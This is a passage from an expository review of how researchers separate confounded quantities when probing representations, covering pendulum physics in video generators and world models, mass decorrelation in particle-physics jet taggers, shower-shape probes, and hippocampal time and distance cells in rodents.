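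From a single frame, only Wan reproduced it, and only in three of four random seeds. Hunyuan, the second most accurate model, left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees. Hunyuan passed when given a lead-in, so it had learned the law. With a single frame, it failed to infer the starting state, because one frame gives a position but no velocity.

Errors can also arise when a model passes the state from one two-second window to the next, because each new window starts from the model's own previous output. When Li and colleagues substituted the true frames, the horizontal error after the first window fell by 61 to 76 percent. A video can therefore drift even when the model follows the physical law, because later windows can start from the wrong position and velocity.

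The study also separates two confounded inputs, the image and the lamp's length given as a number, which always agreed in training. When Li and colleagues changed only the number, by enough to alter the natural period by 17 percent, the period of Wan's lamp changed by a median of 0.31 percent. The models were taking the period from the image. At lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the motion generated by Wan, Hunyuan and Helios always corresponded to a length beyond the training range, in the correct direction. This is clear evidence that the models were not imitating the nearest training example.

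Every simulated video had the same scale, 20.4 mm per pixel, so length in metres and length in pixels remained confounded. A lamp twice as long, filmed at half the scale, would look the same but should take 1.41 times as long to swing. A test on a photograph of a real lamp succeeded, but it used the same scale to compare lengths, so it does not separate the two either. The lamp's total mass cancels out of the equation, so the results concern length and mass distribution, not mass itself. Li and colleagues judged the models by their videos and did not probe their activations.

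### Velocity probes and a shuffled-target control

A single frame doesn't show velocity, which also matters for networks that control simulated machines. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three networks that compress images into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predict how the latent will change after an action. The networks were TD-MPC2, LeWM and DreamerV3, which Bao had probed for pendulum energy. The simulated machines were a pendulum, a two-joint arm and a cart with a pole hinged to it.

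The researchers decoded positions and velocities with small nonlinear probes and split the data by episode. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of a shuffled-target control's error. In most conditions, position errors were 0 to 7 percent and velocity errors were 3 to 22 percent. The velocity errors below are for the cart and pole.

| Network's input | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 131% | 130% |
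| Three frames | 11% | 10% |
| Three frames and the true velocities | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| True positions and velocities, no images | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The one-frame networks receive position and appearance but no motion. Their probes do worse than the control, so neither position nor appearance accounts for the much better scores with three frames. But the frames are always the same time apart, so the probes cannot separate velocity from displacement between frames.

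For LeWM with images, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used a probe that takes three consecutive latents. Such a probe can calculate velocity by subtracting one position from another, so its success would show that the three latents together contain velocity, but not that any single latent does. The 130 percent error presumably comes from a probe on one latent, since three latents would give the probe three positions even if the network saw only one frame at a time.

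For their shuffled-target control, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train a probe on the simulator's true state, without using the world models. They randomly reassign the target values for training and test the probe against the correct ones. The probe can learn little more than a typical value, so its error provides a common scale for errors in different units. Like Hewitt and Liang's shuffled labels, this control cannot detect whether a probe relies on a confounder.

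Speed was confounded with elapsed time because episodes began with velocities near zero. Velocity was also linked to position and recent actions, because a controller pushed the cart back when it neared the end of its rail. The one-frame comparison controls for position in TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but DreamerV3, which keeps a memory of earlier images and actions, had no one-frame version. A baseline that predicted velocity from time, position and past actions would control for all three.

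The control also doesn't test the effect of changes in appearance. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) altered features such as brightness, colour and texture while leaving the physical state the same. LeWM's latents then misordered between 10 and 20 percent of the physical comparisons they had previously ordered correctly, depending on the task. A velocity probe fitted and tested under one lighting condition could score well and still fail when the lighting changed.

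### Mass after the camera moves

*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) provides the clearest test of how much a fixed camera matters. It uses simulated boxes whose mass and friction vary independently of size and colour. A puck hits each box twice at known speeds, and the network receives both clips in full. A third clip stops at the moment of impact, and a linear readout of the frozen activations predicts how far the box will slide. The table gives the R² of these predictions.

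| Source of the readout | Fixed camera, empty table | Varied camera, lighting and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Differences between frames | 0.996 | 0.944 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 |
| Puck speed alone | 0.524 | 0.514 |

With a fixed camera, training makes almost no difference, because a box sliding a given distance always produces the same pattern of pixels. A linear probe on raw pixels decodes the mass with an R² of 0.983, slightly better than the 0.965 from V-JEPA 2. When the camera moves between clips, the untrained network loses its advantage over puck speed alone, while V-JEPA 2 keeps nearly all of its advantage. Replacing the first two clips with those of another box removes the advantage in every case, so the readout uses the box's own motion.

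The prediction may still depend on sliding distance rather than mass. Removing the directions that encode mass from V-JEPA 2 lowers its R² by 0.333 with the varied camera, but heavier boxes also slide shorter distances, so those directions probably encode distance as well. Mehta and Baviskar think the readout relies on distance.

A set of videos in which boxes of different mass slide the same distance would separate mass from distance. For example, if a 0.3 kg puck hits two boxes at the same speed and both collisions are equally bouncy, a 0.3 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.25 slides as far as a 0.45 kg box with a coefficient of 0.16. The lighter box starts 25 percent faster but also slows down faster. A probe should distinguish the two boxes if it reads mass, but not if it reads distance.

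Mehta and Baviskar drew their test boxes from the same ranges as the boxes used for fitting, so their result supports generalisation to new viewpoints but not to new masses. No other result here shows a network representing mass outside its fitted range either. For speed, the evidence suggests that V-JEPA 2 encodes information about motion that survives moderate changes of camera. It does not show that any network encodes speed in metres per second independently of displacement and scale. The strongest result outside the training range is for the length of a hanging lamp, which the best generators inferred correctly beyond the lengths they had trained on, though only at a single camera scale.

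## Particle detectors: removing jet mass and shower energy

Particle physicists have worked on a related problem for more than a decade. They train classifiers to identify what produced the debris of a collision, and the debris's mass is often the easiest clue. To find out what else a classifier has learned, or to make it ignore mass, they have to remove the effect of mass from data in which most other features vary with it.

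### Jets and their mass

Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce quarks and gluons, which turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Heavy particles such as the W boson, the Higgs boson and the top quark also decay into quarks. If the heavy particle moves fast enough, its decay products overlap and look like a single jet. A jet classifier, or tagger, is used to distinguish these jets from the far more common background jets, which come from ordinary quarks and gluons.

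The jet mass is the mass a single particle would have if it carried the jet's total energy and momentum. For a jet from a W boson it is usually near 80 GeV, the mass of the W, while background jets have a broad range of masses. A classifier trained to find W jets can therefore do well by favouring jets near 80 GeV.

Jet mass is also easy to decode. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise jets from top quarks and probed it for jet mass. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.881 at the embedding, where the network still handles each particle separately, and 0.974 by the first layer. Training may contribute little to the first score, because for jets of similar momentum the squared mass is close to a sum of contributions from the individual particles.

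Physicists searching for an unknown particle often need a jet classifier whose output doesn't depend on jet mass. They plot the masses of the jets the classifier accepts. The background should form a smooth curve, and the particle would add a bump at its own mass. They estimate the background under the bump from the jets with masses on either side of it. If the classifier accepts jets of a certain mass more often, the accepted background has a bump there too. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025) calls removing this dependence on mass (mass decorrelation) crucial when physicists use the mass to estimate the background.

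A classifier that lets through more background can even be better for a search. Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, give the approximate significance of a signal as

S / √(B + σ²)

where S and B are the numbers of accepted signal and background events and σ is the systematic uncertainty in the background. With 100 signal events and 400 background events known to within 100, the significance is 0.98. With 1,600 background events known to within 20, it is 2.2.

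### Planing

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, used reweighting to find out which variables help a classifier. They named the method planing, after the woodworking technique for smoothing a surface:

1. Choose a variable, such as mass, and make one histogram of it for the signal and another for the background.
2. Give each event the weight w = C/n, where n is the number of events in its bin and C is a constant. Both weighted histograms are now flat.
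3. Train a new network on the weighted events.
4. Compare its performance with that of a network trained on the unweighted events. The fall measures how much the variable helped to separate signal from background.
5. If the new network still beats guessing, plane another variable as well and repeat.

An invented dataset contains 100 W jets and 100 background jets. Each jet is either light or heavy, and its energy is concentrated in either one or two cores.

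| | Light, one core | Light, two cores | Heavy, one core | Heavy, two cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W jets | 2 | 18 | 8 | 72 |
| Background jets | 64 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Calling every heavy jet a W is right 80 percent of the time. To plane the mass with C = 50, the researcher gives each of the 20 light W jets a weight of 50/20 = 2.5 and each of the 80 heavy ones a weight of 50/80 = 0.625. Background jets get the reverse weights, 0.625 for light jets and 2.5 for heavy ones. Each class now has a total weight of 50 in each mass bin, so predicting the class from mass alone is no better than guessing.

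The number of cores still helps identify W jets after planing. Labeling every jet with two cores a W is right 81 percent of the time before planing and 75 percent after it, and no other rule based on mass and cores does better in either case. The best accuracy falls by six points, even though this rule never uses mass, because heavy background jets have two cores more often than light ones and planing gives the heavy ones more weight. A fall in performance therefore shows that the information separating the classes varies with mass. It doesn't show that the original network uses mass, which would require testing that network.

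Chang and colleagues tested planing on a case where they knew the answer. They simulated a signal, in which a hypothetical heavy particle called the Z′ decays into an electron and a positron, and a background, in which a photon produces the same pair. In one version of the model, theory implies that signal and background differ only in the pair's mass. The networks received only the energies and momenta. Chang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random signal event higher than a random background event, so guessing gives 0.5.

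| Training data | Network without hidden layers | Network with three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| Mass planed | 0.506 | 0.494 |

Planing the mass removed all the useful information, as theory predicts. The gap between the networks in the first row also shows that this information was nonlinear in the inputs, as mass is.

In another version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles, which also affects the directions of the electron and positron. Planing the mass then left the simpler network with an AUC of 0.627. Its output had a 0.90 correlation with a variable that compares how closely the two particles follow the beam. When Chang and colleagues planed that variable together with the mass, the two networks' AUCs fell to 0.524 and 0.532. They found the second variable by looking at the planed distributions and using their knowledge of the physics.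 This would be harder with a less familiar signal.

### Reweighting or a narrow window

Chang and colleagues took the weighting scheme from *Jet-Images* (de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues, 2015). De Oliveira's team had trained networks to recognise W jets from images of 25 by 25 pixels, where each pixel recorded the energy deposited in one part of the detector. The networks outperformed pairs of standard variables, and the team wanted to know what else the networks had learned.

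Two tests each controlled for three variables at once: jet mass, momentum transverse to the beam, and a measure of whether a jet has two cores instead of one. The first test reweighted the jets so that these variables had nearly the same joint distribution in both classes. The second used only jets with masses between 79 and 81 GeV and similarly narrow limits on the other two variables, with no weighting except an earlier correction for momentum.

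Reweighting uses jets across the whole range, but it creates an artificial population, which de Oliveira and colleagues call non-physical. Rare jets can also dominate the result. In the example above, the 100 weighted W jets are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones. If only one of the 100 were light, its weight would equal that of the other 99 combined, and the sample would be about as informative as four equally weighted jets.

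A narrow window keeps real jets in nearly their natural proportions, but it discards most of the data. The result also applies only inside the window, so a network could behave differently at 70 or 90 GeV. Using several windows would test this, but would require simulating many more jets.

Networks trained on ordinary jets still did better than chance in both tests. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, this is good evidence that the networks had learned something beyond the three variables. They had probably learned, in part, the pattern of weaker radiation around the cores. A W jet radiates mostly between its two cores, while a gluon jet radiates more around them. A standard measure of this pattern accounted for much, but not all, of the remaining performance.

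The networks had not fully learned the jet mass either, although it is very useful for telling the classes apart. Combining a network's output with the jet mass separated the classes better than the output alone, whereas adding the two-core measure made no difference.

### The cost of ignoring mass

By 2019, physicists were using planing to build classifiers as well as to study them. Bradshaw and colleagues compared it with other ways of making a classifier ignore mass. Their networks received 11 measures of a jet's internal structure, but not its mass or momentum. For a signal with two cores and a mass of 200 GeV, the results were:

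| Method | AUC | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No decorrelation | 0.872 | 409 |
| Rescaling the inputs within each mass bin | 0.829 | 421 |
| Adversarial training | 0.807 | 49,429 |
| Planing | 0.778 | 406 |

In adversarial training, a second network predicts the mass from the classifier's output, and the training penalises the classifier when the prediction is accurate. Planing was much faster but had the lowest AUC of the four. With each network set to accept half the signal, the ordinary one let through 1 in 15 background jets and the planed one nearly three times as many. However, the planed network distorted the background's mass distribution only about a quarter as much as the ordinary one, by the measure that Bradshaw and colleagues used.

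Bradshaw and colleagues trained the planed network on weighted jets but tested it on unweighted ones, because real collisions come without weights. A probe's test set needs the weights too. Otherwise, a probe that reads the confounder can still score well, because the original correlation remains in the test set.

### When other features reveal the mass

The main objection to all these methods is that the remaining features can reveal the removed variable. For example, the ordinary network of Bradshaw and colleagues never received the mass, yet the background jets it accepted clustered around the signal's mass. One of its inputs was closely related to the ratio of mass to momentum.

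This objection matters less when the purpose of planing is to measure what a variable contributes. After planing, mass has the same distribution in both classes, so a network that infers the mass from other features gains nothing from the mass alone. The mass could still help in combination with another feature, for example if two cores are stronger evidence for a W at low mass.

Kasieczka and Shih (2020) point out in *DisCo Fever* that planing does not guarantee independence between mass and the other features. This limitation matters more when the classifier has to ignore mass. In the example with 200 jets, planing leaves the best rule unchanged, and that rule accepts 60 percent of heavy background jets but only 20 percent of light ones. Selecting jets with this rule therefore raises the share of heavy jets in the background from 20 percent to 43 percent.

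Kasieczka and Shih's solution is to constrain the classifier's output, whatever features it comes from. They add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × (distance correlation between mass and output)²

They calculate the penalty for background jets only, and λ sets its strength. The distance correlation is zero only if mass and output are completely independent. To calculate it, one compares jets and measures the gaps between their masses and between their outputs. The squared distance covariance is

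- the average product of the mass gap and the output gap for the same pair of jets,
- plus the average mass gap times the average output gap,
- minus twice the average product when the mass gap compares a jet with one partner and the output gap compares it with another.

The squared distance correlation between jet mass and the network's output is their squared distance covariance, divided by the square root of the product of the mass's squared distance covariance with itself and the output's with itself. It lies between 0 and 1.

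Distance correlation can detect a dependence that ordinary correlation misses. Suppose three jets have masses of 70, 80 and 90 GeV and outputs of 1, 0 and 1. The ordinary correlation is zero because the output falls and then rises by the same amount, but the squared distance correlation is 0.32.

In tests on W jets, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training and was much easier to tune. Planing matched the penalty at one setting of λ, but it offers only that one compromise between accuracy and independence from jet mass. Increasing λ reduced the dependence further.

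The penalty applies only to the output, so a probe might still recover mass from the network's inner layers. A network may even need to represent mass to cancel its effect on the output. One older method cancels this effect explicitly, by subtracting a multiple of a mass-dependent quantity from the two-core measure. Kasieczka and Shih did not probe their networks, so their results do not show whether the penalty removes mass from the activations.

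### Simulating a range of masses

Some current work changes the simulated data instead. In *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) lists adversarial training and loss penalties among earlier proposals but does not use them. The real Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV, but the collaboration trained its transformer on Higgs-like particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV so that the network would not learn to select one particular mass.

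The Higgs-like particles decayed into pairs of W bosons. CMS also varied the mass of the W, keeping it at 0.64 times the parent's mass. If the W had stayed at 80 GeV, the relative masses inside the jet would have revealed the parent's mass. The classifier accepts more than half of the jets from Higgs decays to W bosons and 1 percent of the background.

Simulating new masses avoids the extreme weights of planing because the researcher can produce as many rare cases as needed. But it doesn't guarantee independence, and CMS still found some discrepancy in the tails when it checked the decorrelation. The 2026 design is one collaboration's choice for one classifier, so it doesn't show that physicists have abandoned weights or penalties.

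### Shower shape at a given energy

A particle that enters a dense block of material produces a shower of other particles, and the detector records where they deposit their energy. More energetic particles tend to produce deeper showers, so a probe for depth can succeed by reading the original particle's energy instead. Kakati (2026) removed this confounder in *Shared Is Not Enough* by changing the probe's target.

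Kakati simulated particles entering a block of lead. Each image combined the showers of 5 to 20 particles. Two numbers describe how a shower's energy is distributed in depth: T, the depth at which it deposits the most energy, and α, which controls the shape of the profile. The simulator draws both from distributions that depend on the particle's energy E. Kakati first standardised their logarithms at that energy:

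u = (ln α − μ_α(E)) / σ_α(E)
v = (ln T − μ_T(E)) / σ_T(E)

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of ln T for particles of energy E. As an invented example, suppose μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 at one energy, and μ = 1.9 and σ = 0.1 at a higher one. A shower with ln T = 1.7 then has v = +1 at the lower energy, where it is deeper than average, and v = −2 at the higher one, where it is unusually shallow.

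Because u and v have a correlation ρ(E), Kakati combined them into two independent targets:

z₁ = (v + u) / √(2(1 + ρ(E)))
z₂ = (v − u) / √(2(1 − ρ(E)))

At every energy, both targets follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so energy alone cannot predict them. Kakati checked this by fitting z₁ from energy alone, and the fit scored at or below zero.

The probes take their input from four kinds of trained image encoder. I-JEPA, like the video model V-JEPA 2, learns by predicting its own representation of hidden regions, using a small extra network called a predictor. SimCLR and BYOL learn to give similar representations to two images of the same particles. Each score is the median error in z₁ from a constant guess minus the median error from the probe. The maximum score is 0.665, so a score of 0.1 means the probe reduced the error by about 15 percent.

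| Encoder | Probe with 85,000 parameters | Probe with 7,800 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, default predictor | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| SimCLR | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| BYOL | 0.155 | 0.079 |
| I-JEPA, wider predictor | 0.233 | 0.154 |
| Untrained | 0.310 | 0.074 |

Energy alone cannot explain any of these scores. But the larger probe did better on the untrained encoder than on any trained one, and it scored 0.322 on the raw image, so its scores are not evidence that training made shower shape easier to read. With the smaller probe, the wider I-JEPA scored twice as high as the untrained encoder, but the probe on the untrained encoder was still improving when Kakati stopped fitting it. Kakati draws conclusions only from comparisons between trained encoders, where widening the predictor clearly helped.

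A probe needs the shower's energy to convert depth into z₁, because the average and standard deviation of depth depend on energy. An encoder that stored depth perfectly but lost the energy would therefore score poorly. The default I-JEPA also had a lower energy score than SimCLR (0.314 against 0.389), which could account for part of its low shape score.

### Changing the target or the weights

Unlike reweighting, which changes how much each example counts, standardising changes the probe's target from a shower's depth to its depth relative to other showers of the same energy. Every example keeps its full weight, which avoids extreme weights, but the researcher must know the target's average and spread at each energy. Kakati could take these from the simulator, but a researcher using real detector data would have to estimate them.

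Rai and Ganguly used a similar method to compare two measures of jet structure. They subtracted the part of each measure that jet mass predicts and probed for the remainder. The measure based on energy correlations was still easier to read than the one based on the number of cores, so mass does not explain that difference. Subtracting the average predicted from mass is weaker than Kakati's method, because the spread of the remainder can still depend on mass.

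Reweighting fails when the dataset lacks the necessary combinations. In the earlier design with four springs, only the energy of 2 occurs at both amplitudes. Weights can make energy independent of amplitude only by excluding every other energy, which leaves nothing to predict, or by excluding every spring of one amplitude, which amounts to selecting a narrow window. To avoid both, the researcher has to simulate more springs.

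Standardising has a different problem with springs. If stiffness and amplitude vary independently, subtracting the average log energy at each amplitude leaves only the variation in log stiffness. A probe for standardised energy is then a probe for stiffness, and it could score perfectly on a network that never computes energy. This problem doesn't arise for Kakati's showers, because shape is a separate quantity whose distribution depends on energy, while a spring's energy is by definition a product of stiffness and squared amplitude.

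## Rats on a treadmill: elapsed time against distance run

Neuroscientists who record from living brains face the same decoding problem. They look for the quantity that a cell's firing follows, but the animal's behaviour can make that quantity vary together with others. A much-studied example comes from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Many of its cells are place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. Others, called time cells, fire at a particular moment, such as 8 seconds into a treadmill run, even though the animal stays where it is.

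A rat that runs at 42 cm per second for 8 seconds covers 336 cm. If it always runs at that speed, a cell that fires after 8 seconds can't be distinguished from one that fires after 336 cm. The cell could plausibly be tracking distance, because many theories hold that the hippocampus estimates how far an animal has travelled by adding up the animal's movements, a process called path integration.

### Varying the treadmill speed

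Kraus and colleagues (2013), in *Hippocampal "time cells"*, varied the speed of the treadmill to separate elapsed time from distance run. *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells* (Abramson, Kraus and colleagues, 2023) describes the design in more detail. Six rats ran on a treadmill built into a figure-8 maze. They received a little water before and after each run, which kept their snouts at the water port and their position nearly constant. Each session had 31 to 57 runs, each at a random speed between 35 and 49 cm per second. The runs had a fixed duration in some sessions and a fixed distance in others.

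A time cell and a distance cell that fire together at the middle speed should separate at the extremes:

| Treadmill speed | Time cell fires at | Distance cell fires at |
|---|---|---|
| 35 cm/s | 8 s (280 cm) | 9.6 s (336 cm) |
| 42 cm/s | 8 s (336 cm) | 8 s (336 cm) |
| 49 cm/s | 8 s (392 cm) | 6.9 s (336 cm) |

Kraus and colleagues found cells of both types, but time and distance both strongly influenced most of the neurons. According to NeuWrite San Diego's *The hippocampus* (2013), 43 percent of the neurons were active during the runs, and only a small portion followed time alone or distance alone. In a follow-up, *During running in place, grid cells integrate elapsed time and distance run* (2015), Kraus, Brandon and colleagues used the same task to study grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal explores, and concluded that these cells integrate both quantities.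 According to Medical Xpress' *'Odometer neurons' encode distance traveled and elapsed time* (2015), there had been no direct evidence until then that grid cells signal either one.

### A correlation of 0.98

A cell that seems to follow both quantities may really combine them, or the data may be too weak to separate them. The range of speeds was narrow, and its effect on the correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose time t is spread evenly over a run of length T, and speed v is independent of t, with mean μ and variance σ². Distance is d = vt, so

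Cov(t, d) = μ Var(t) = μT²/12

Var(d) = (μ² + σ²)T²/3 − μ²T²/4 = μ²T²/12 + σ²T²/3

The squared correlation is the square of the covariance divided by the product of the two variances. The run length cancels, which leaves

R² = 1 / (1 + 4σ²/μ²)

For speeds spread evenly from 35 to 49, the mean μ is 42 and the variance σ² is 14²/12, or 16.3. The ratio σ²/μ² is 1/108, so R² is 27/28, or 0.964, and the correlation is 0.98. Fixed-distance sessions give almost the same value.

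A decoder that read only distance would explain 96 percent of the variance of time. On a 16-second run its typical error would be about 0.9 seconds, so it could easily be mistaken for a decoder that reads time with slight noise. A linear regression that includes both quantities can use only the remaining 1/28 of the variance to distinguish them, so the standard errors of their coefficients are 5.3 times as large as they would be if the quantities were uncorrelated. If the regression also assumes a slightly wrong shape for a cell's response, the term for the second quantity can fit the resulting error, making the cell seem to follow both.

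Comparing when a cell fires on fast and slow runs is more informative than a pooled regression score. Speed is constant within a run, so time and distance rise in exact proportion, and most of the variation in the pooled data comes from within runs. Only differences between runs can separate the two quantities, and plotting one firing time per run against speed isolates them. In the table above, the distance cell fires 2.7 seconds earlier on the fastest run than on the slowest, while the time cell's firing time does not change. Even if firing times varied randomly by about 1 second from run to run, 40 runs would put the two predictions about five standard errors apart.

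The comparison works less well for cells that fire early. If a cell fires after 42 cm, its firing time shifts by only a third of a second, so the same random variation would hide the shift.

The range of a randomised parameter limits how well randomising it separates two quantities. If the fastest speed were twice the slowest, R² between time and distance would still be 0.87, and with a fourfold range it would be 0.68. Even if speeds were spread evenly from zero upwards, R² would be 0.43, because distance is speed multiplied by time. The same limit applies to the range of clip lengths in video and starting energies in damped springs. Researchers who randomise a parameter should therefore calculate the remaining correlation and use it to choose the range or the analysis. Stopping the belt for a random interval in the middle of a run would separate time and distance further, since time would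 pass without the rat covering any distance, although the rat might treat the stop as the end of the run.

### Fixed-time and fixed-distance sessions

Abramson and colleagues returned to the 2013 data and asked whether the type of session affected what the cells followed. They analysed 679 of 930 recorded cells, keeping those that fired clearly in at least 10 runs. For each run they found the onset of the burst of firing that contained the cell's peak, then compared how much the onset varied across runs when measured in time and in distance:

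CellType = (distance variance − time variance) / (distance variance + time variance)

An ideal time cell always fires at the same elapsed time, so its time variance is zero and it scores 1. An ideal distance cell scores −1. Abramson and colleagues classified all cells with positive scores as time cells and all cells with negative scores as distance cells.

| Session | Distance cells | Time cells |
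|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 298 (67%) | 146 (33%) |
| Fixed time | 76 (32%) | 159 (68%) |

The variances must be in the same units before they can be compared. The published formula multiplies the squared distances by speed, which does not give seconds squared. Applied as written, it would classify nearly every cell as a time cell, so the actual analysis presumably divided by speed squared.

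The classification has no category for cells that follow both quantities, and noise pulls the scores towards zero. With the variances in matching units, a pure time cell that fires at 8 seconds, give or take 1 second, would score only about 0.23. Some of the minority cells in each type of session may therefore be misclassified. Abramson and colleagues found similar proportions with two stricter measures that left unclear cells unclassified.

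Cells recorded in the same session are not independent, so counting all 679 as separate observations overstates the evidence, as does counting every frame of one spring trajectory. A better test randomly reassigned the labels "fixed time" and "fixed distance" among whole sessions, 1,000 times. The real difference was still well outside the range of the shuffled ones. Five of the six rats showed the effect individually, but three of the six had run only one type of session, so their results were compared with the pooled proportions from all the rats.

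The end of the run could have created the effect, because the treadmill stops at a fixed time in one type of session and at a fixed distance in the other. If the stop cuts off a cell's firing, the measured peak moves with the stop. Abramson and colleagues therefore used the onset of firing, not the peak. A reviewer objected that the onset depends on only the earliest spikes and is sensitive to noise, and the team repeated the analysis with the peak and got comparable results. In the shuffling test, they also cut all runs to 16 seconds so that the data ended at the same time in both types of session.

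Abramson and colleagues originally described the result as predictive coding in their title. They dropped the claim about prediction after a reviewer suggested that the hippocampus may simply devote more cells to whichever quantity matters for the reward. But the cells' firing could also depend on a third quantity, the fraction of the run completed. That fraction is proportional to time in a fixed-time session and to distance in a fixed-distance session. A cell that always fires halfway through the run would therefore count as a time cell in the first and a distance cell in the second, even though its firing depends on the same quantity in both. The paper notes that time and distance can each predict progress towards the reward, but its classification does not include progress separately.

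Some hippocampal cells do seem to scale their firing in this way. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, describe an experiment in which rats waited in a compartment between two parts of a task. When the experimenters lengthened the wait, 37 percent of cells still fired at the same time after it began, while 63 percent fired later in proportion to its length. An equivalent treadmill test would use runs of 16 and 24 seconds, with a signal indicating which to expect. A cell that fires at 8 seconds in the short runs should fire at 8 seconds in the long runs if it follows elapsed time, and at 12 seconds if it follows progress through the run.

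Progress is a less convincing explanation when the animal decides how long to run. O'Keefe and Krupic also review recordings by Villette, Haimerl and others from mice that ran spontaneously on an unpowered treadmill in the dark. Sequences of cell activity followed distance in 14 of 28 sessions, duration in 3 and a mixture in 11. The same cells could switch from one quantity to the other between consecutive days. This is more direct evidence of a change in coding than the comparison by Abramson and colleagues, which used populations of cells from different sessions.

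A claim that a cell encodes time should therefore specify the conditions under which researchers observed the cell. A decoder fitted only on fixed-time runs could succeed on those runs and fail on fixed-distance ones, so a good score in one type of session does not show what the cell represents in general. The claim should also specify the treadmill's location. O'Keefe and Krupic point out that nobody, to their knowledge, had moved the treadmill to another part of the room and checked whether the same time cells still fired. If the cells stopped firing after the move, they would be responding to a time in a particular place.

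### Mice in virtual reality

More recent work has studied cells whose firing isn't limited to one moment. Heldman, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Time or distance encoding by hippocampal neurons via heterogeneous ramping rates*, recorded from mice running on a small treadmill with their heads held still in front of screens. After a brief visual cue, the screens turned grey, and the mouse had to run 180 cm without landmarks and then lick a water port within an unmarked reward zone, usually 40 cm long.

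The task rewards distance, but a mouse could solve it by timing. A mouse that licked after 4.2 seconds, whatever the distance, would succeed at any average speed from 43 to 52 cm per second. In successful, uninterrupted trials the mice averaged 48 cm per second, and their speed profiles were similar from trial to trial. Heldman and colleagues acknowledge that the mice may therefore have tracked either time or distance.

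Only about 9 percent of the main excitatory cells fired at a specific point in the run. Two larger groups changed their firing rate gradually. The cells Heldman and colleagues call PyrUp, 37.2 percent of the total, became at least 1.5 times as active when the mouse started running, and their firing then declined at different rates. PyrDown cells, 19.4 percent, became less active at the start, and their firing then rose at different rates. Because each cell changes at its own rate, the pattern across the population could indicate how much time has passed or how far the mouse has run.

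A regression with time, distance, speed and recent firing as inputs did not favour time or distance. Among the cells that fired at specific points, time significantly influenced 53.8 percent, distance 56.4 percent, and both 42.1 percent. In each of the two ramping groups, time and distance each significantly influenced about half the cells. The rats ran so regularly that the regression had little variation in speed to help it separate time from distance.

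Two other tasks changed what the mice had to estimate. In one, the mouse sat still and waited 4 seconds before licking. About 37 percent of cells behaved like PyrUp cells and 19 percent like PyrDown cells, almost the same as during running. The ramps therefore do not require a change in distance. But this doesn't show that they follow time when the mouse runs, since the treadmill results suggest that coding can change with the task. In the other task, the mouse ran 180 cm and received water automatically. The share of cells that fired at specific points fell to 0.2 percent, even though running speed was similar to that in matched recordings from the main task. PyrDown cells fell to 11.1 percent, while PyrUp cells remained as common but their firing declined more gradually.

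Heldman and colleagues also compared fast and slow trials and found that the ramps, plotted against time, stayed largely the same. They used this to show that the cells were not just following running speed. The result also suggests that the cells followed time rather than distance, because a ramp that followed distance should finish sooner on fast trials. For PyrUp cells, though, the match was clear only in the first three seconds, before the distances run on fast and slow trials had fully diverged.

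The animal's behaviour can provide a separate check on whether it tracks time or distance. In *Hippocampal time cell dynamics evolve with learning to reflect cognitive demands*, mice had to judge when to lick in darkness. Mice tracking distance should have licked earlier on faster trials, but they did not. This is good evidence that the mice were not using distance to decide when to lick, but it does not show whether individual cells also follow distance.

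Finally, Heldman and colleagues used light to silence one type of inhibitory cell in the circuit for the first 3 seconds of the run. This reduced PyrUp activity and, in a separate group of mice, made the animals lick too early. Silencing the same cells near the reward zone had no such effect. The circuit therefore contributes to the mouse's estimate, but the result doesn't show whether the mouse is estimating time or distance, because a lick that is too early in time is also too early in distance. Repeating the intervention on a motorised treadmill over a wide range of speeds would show whether the errors stay constant in seconds or in centimetres.
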